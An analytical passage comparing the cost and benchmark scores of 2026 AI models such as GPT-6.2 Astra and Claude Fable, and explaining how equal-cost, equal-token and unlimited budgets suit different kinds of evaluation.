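The leading models of 2026 differed more in cost than in score. In July, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index at $2.75 a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. Sol was therefore ahead under a limit of $2 a task. When GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis put Astra's cost per task at about 40% of Fable's. The two also tied on its index of coding agents, where Astra's cost was about 60% of Fable's.

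OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* made cost a central part of the November launch:

| Test | New model | Compared with | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 5.2 points higher | less than a third |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.5 points higher | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 9 points higher | less than a third |
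| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | more than twice the pass rate | about a sixth |
| LifeVal (everyday tasks) | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | higher | about a seventh |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the cost of the older model's score should have fallen to about 59% of its original level in that time. By OpenAI's figures, the cost fell to less than a third of its original level, and the score rose as well. But OpenAI chose which tests to highlight, so this is weak evidence that prices in general are falling faster.

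Lower token prices explain only part of the saving. OpenAI cut the price of input and output by 20%, and the price of repeated input by 60%. To bring the cost below a third of its previous level, the new model would need to use at least 58% fewer tokens if a task had no repeated input, or 17% fewer if repeated input had made up the whole cost. Agents send a lot of repeated text, so the true figure is probably in between.

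The 5% figure, which IBTimes UK describes as an estimate, depends on the settings, and Fable's higher effort setting probably raised its cost. If Fable gets nearly the same score at a lower setting, the cost gap for similar work is smaller than in OpenAI's comparison. On the legal test, Astra's cost was about a sixth of Fable's, so a buyer could not apply a single ratio to other work.

Differences in harness can also make such comparisons misleading. HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻* points out that OpenAI took Fable 5.2's score on Terminal-Bench-Science from a run in mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's own figure of 74.6% came from Claude Code at maximum effort.

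### Equal cost, equal tokens or no limit

Someone choosing an agent for everyday work should compare systems at equal cost, counting failed attempts. The cheapest system per success isn't always the best choice, because failures can be expensive too. Suppose that system A solves 80% of tasks for $10 each and system B solves 50% for $1 each. If every failure costs L dollars to put right, the expected costs per task are

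A: 10 + 0.2L
B: 1 + 0.5L

A is cheaper when L is more than $30. B is therefore the better buy for a draft that somebody will check anyway, while A is almost certainly the better buy for a change to a bank's payment software.

An equal token budget suits a researcher who wants to know whether one harness uses the same model more efficiently than another. It keeps price changes out of the comparison, as Kapoor and colleagues advise. The researcher has to count tokens the same way for each harness, as the doubtful totals for Goose show.

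An equal token limit can be a poor way to compare different models. In July, a million output tokens cost $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $6 from the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, so using the full amount under a limit of a million output tokens would have cost five times as much with Sol. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens may represent different amounts of text.

A test to find out whether a model has an ability at all, especially a dangerous one, should have no practical spending limit. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the difficulty for testers, who get better results from reasoning models by spending more, while the price of any given result falls quickly. A tester who stopped at $26 a puzzle in December 2024 would have recorded 75.7% for o3 and missed a level of performance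 that anyone could buy a year later for less than $12 a puzzle.

Every tester's budget is limited, so a single score from a large run may still understate what the agent can do. Testers can check by raising the budget until the score stops improving, as METR did when it gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. If the score is still rising at the largest budget they can afford, it is only a lower bound on the agent's ability.
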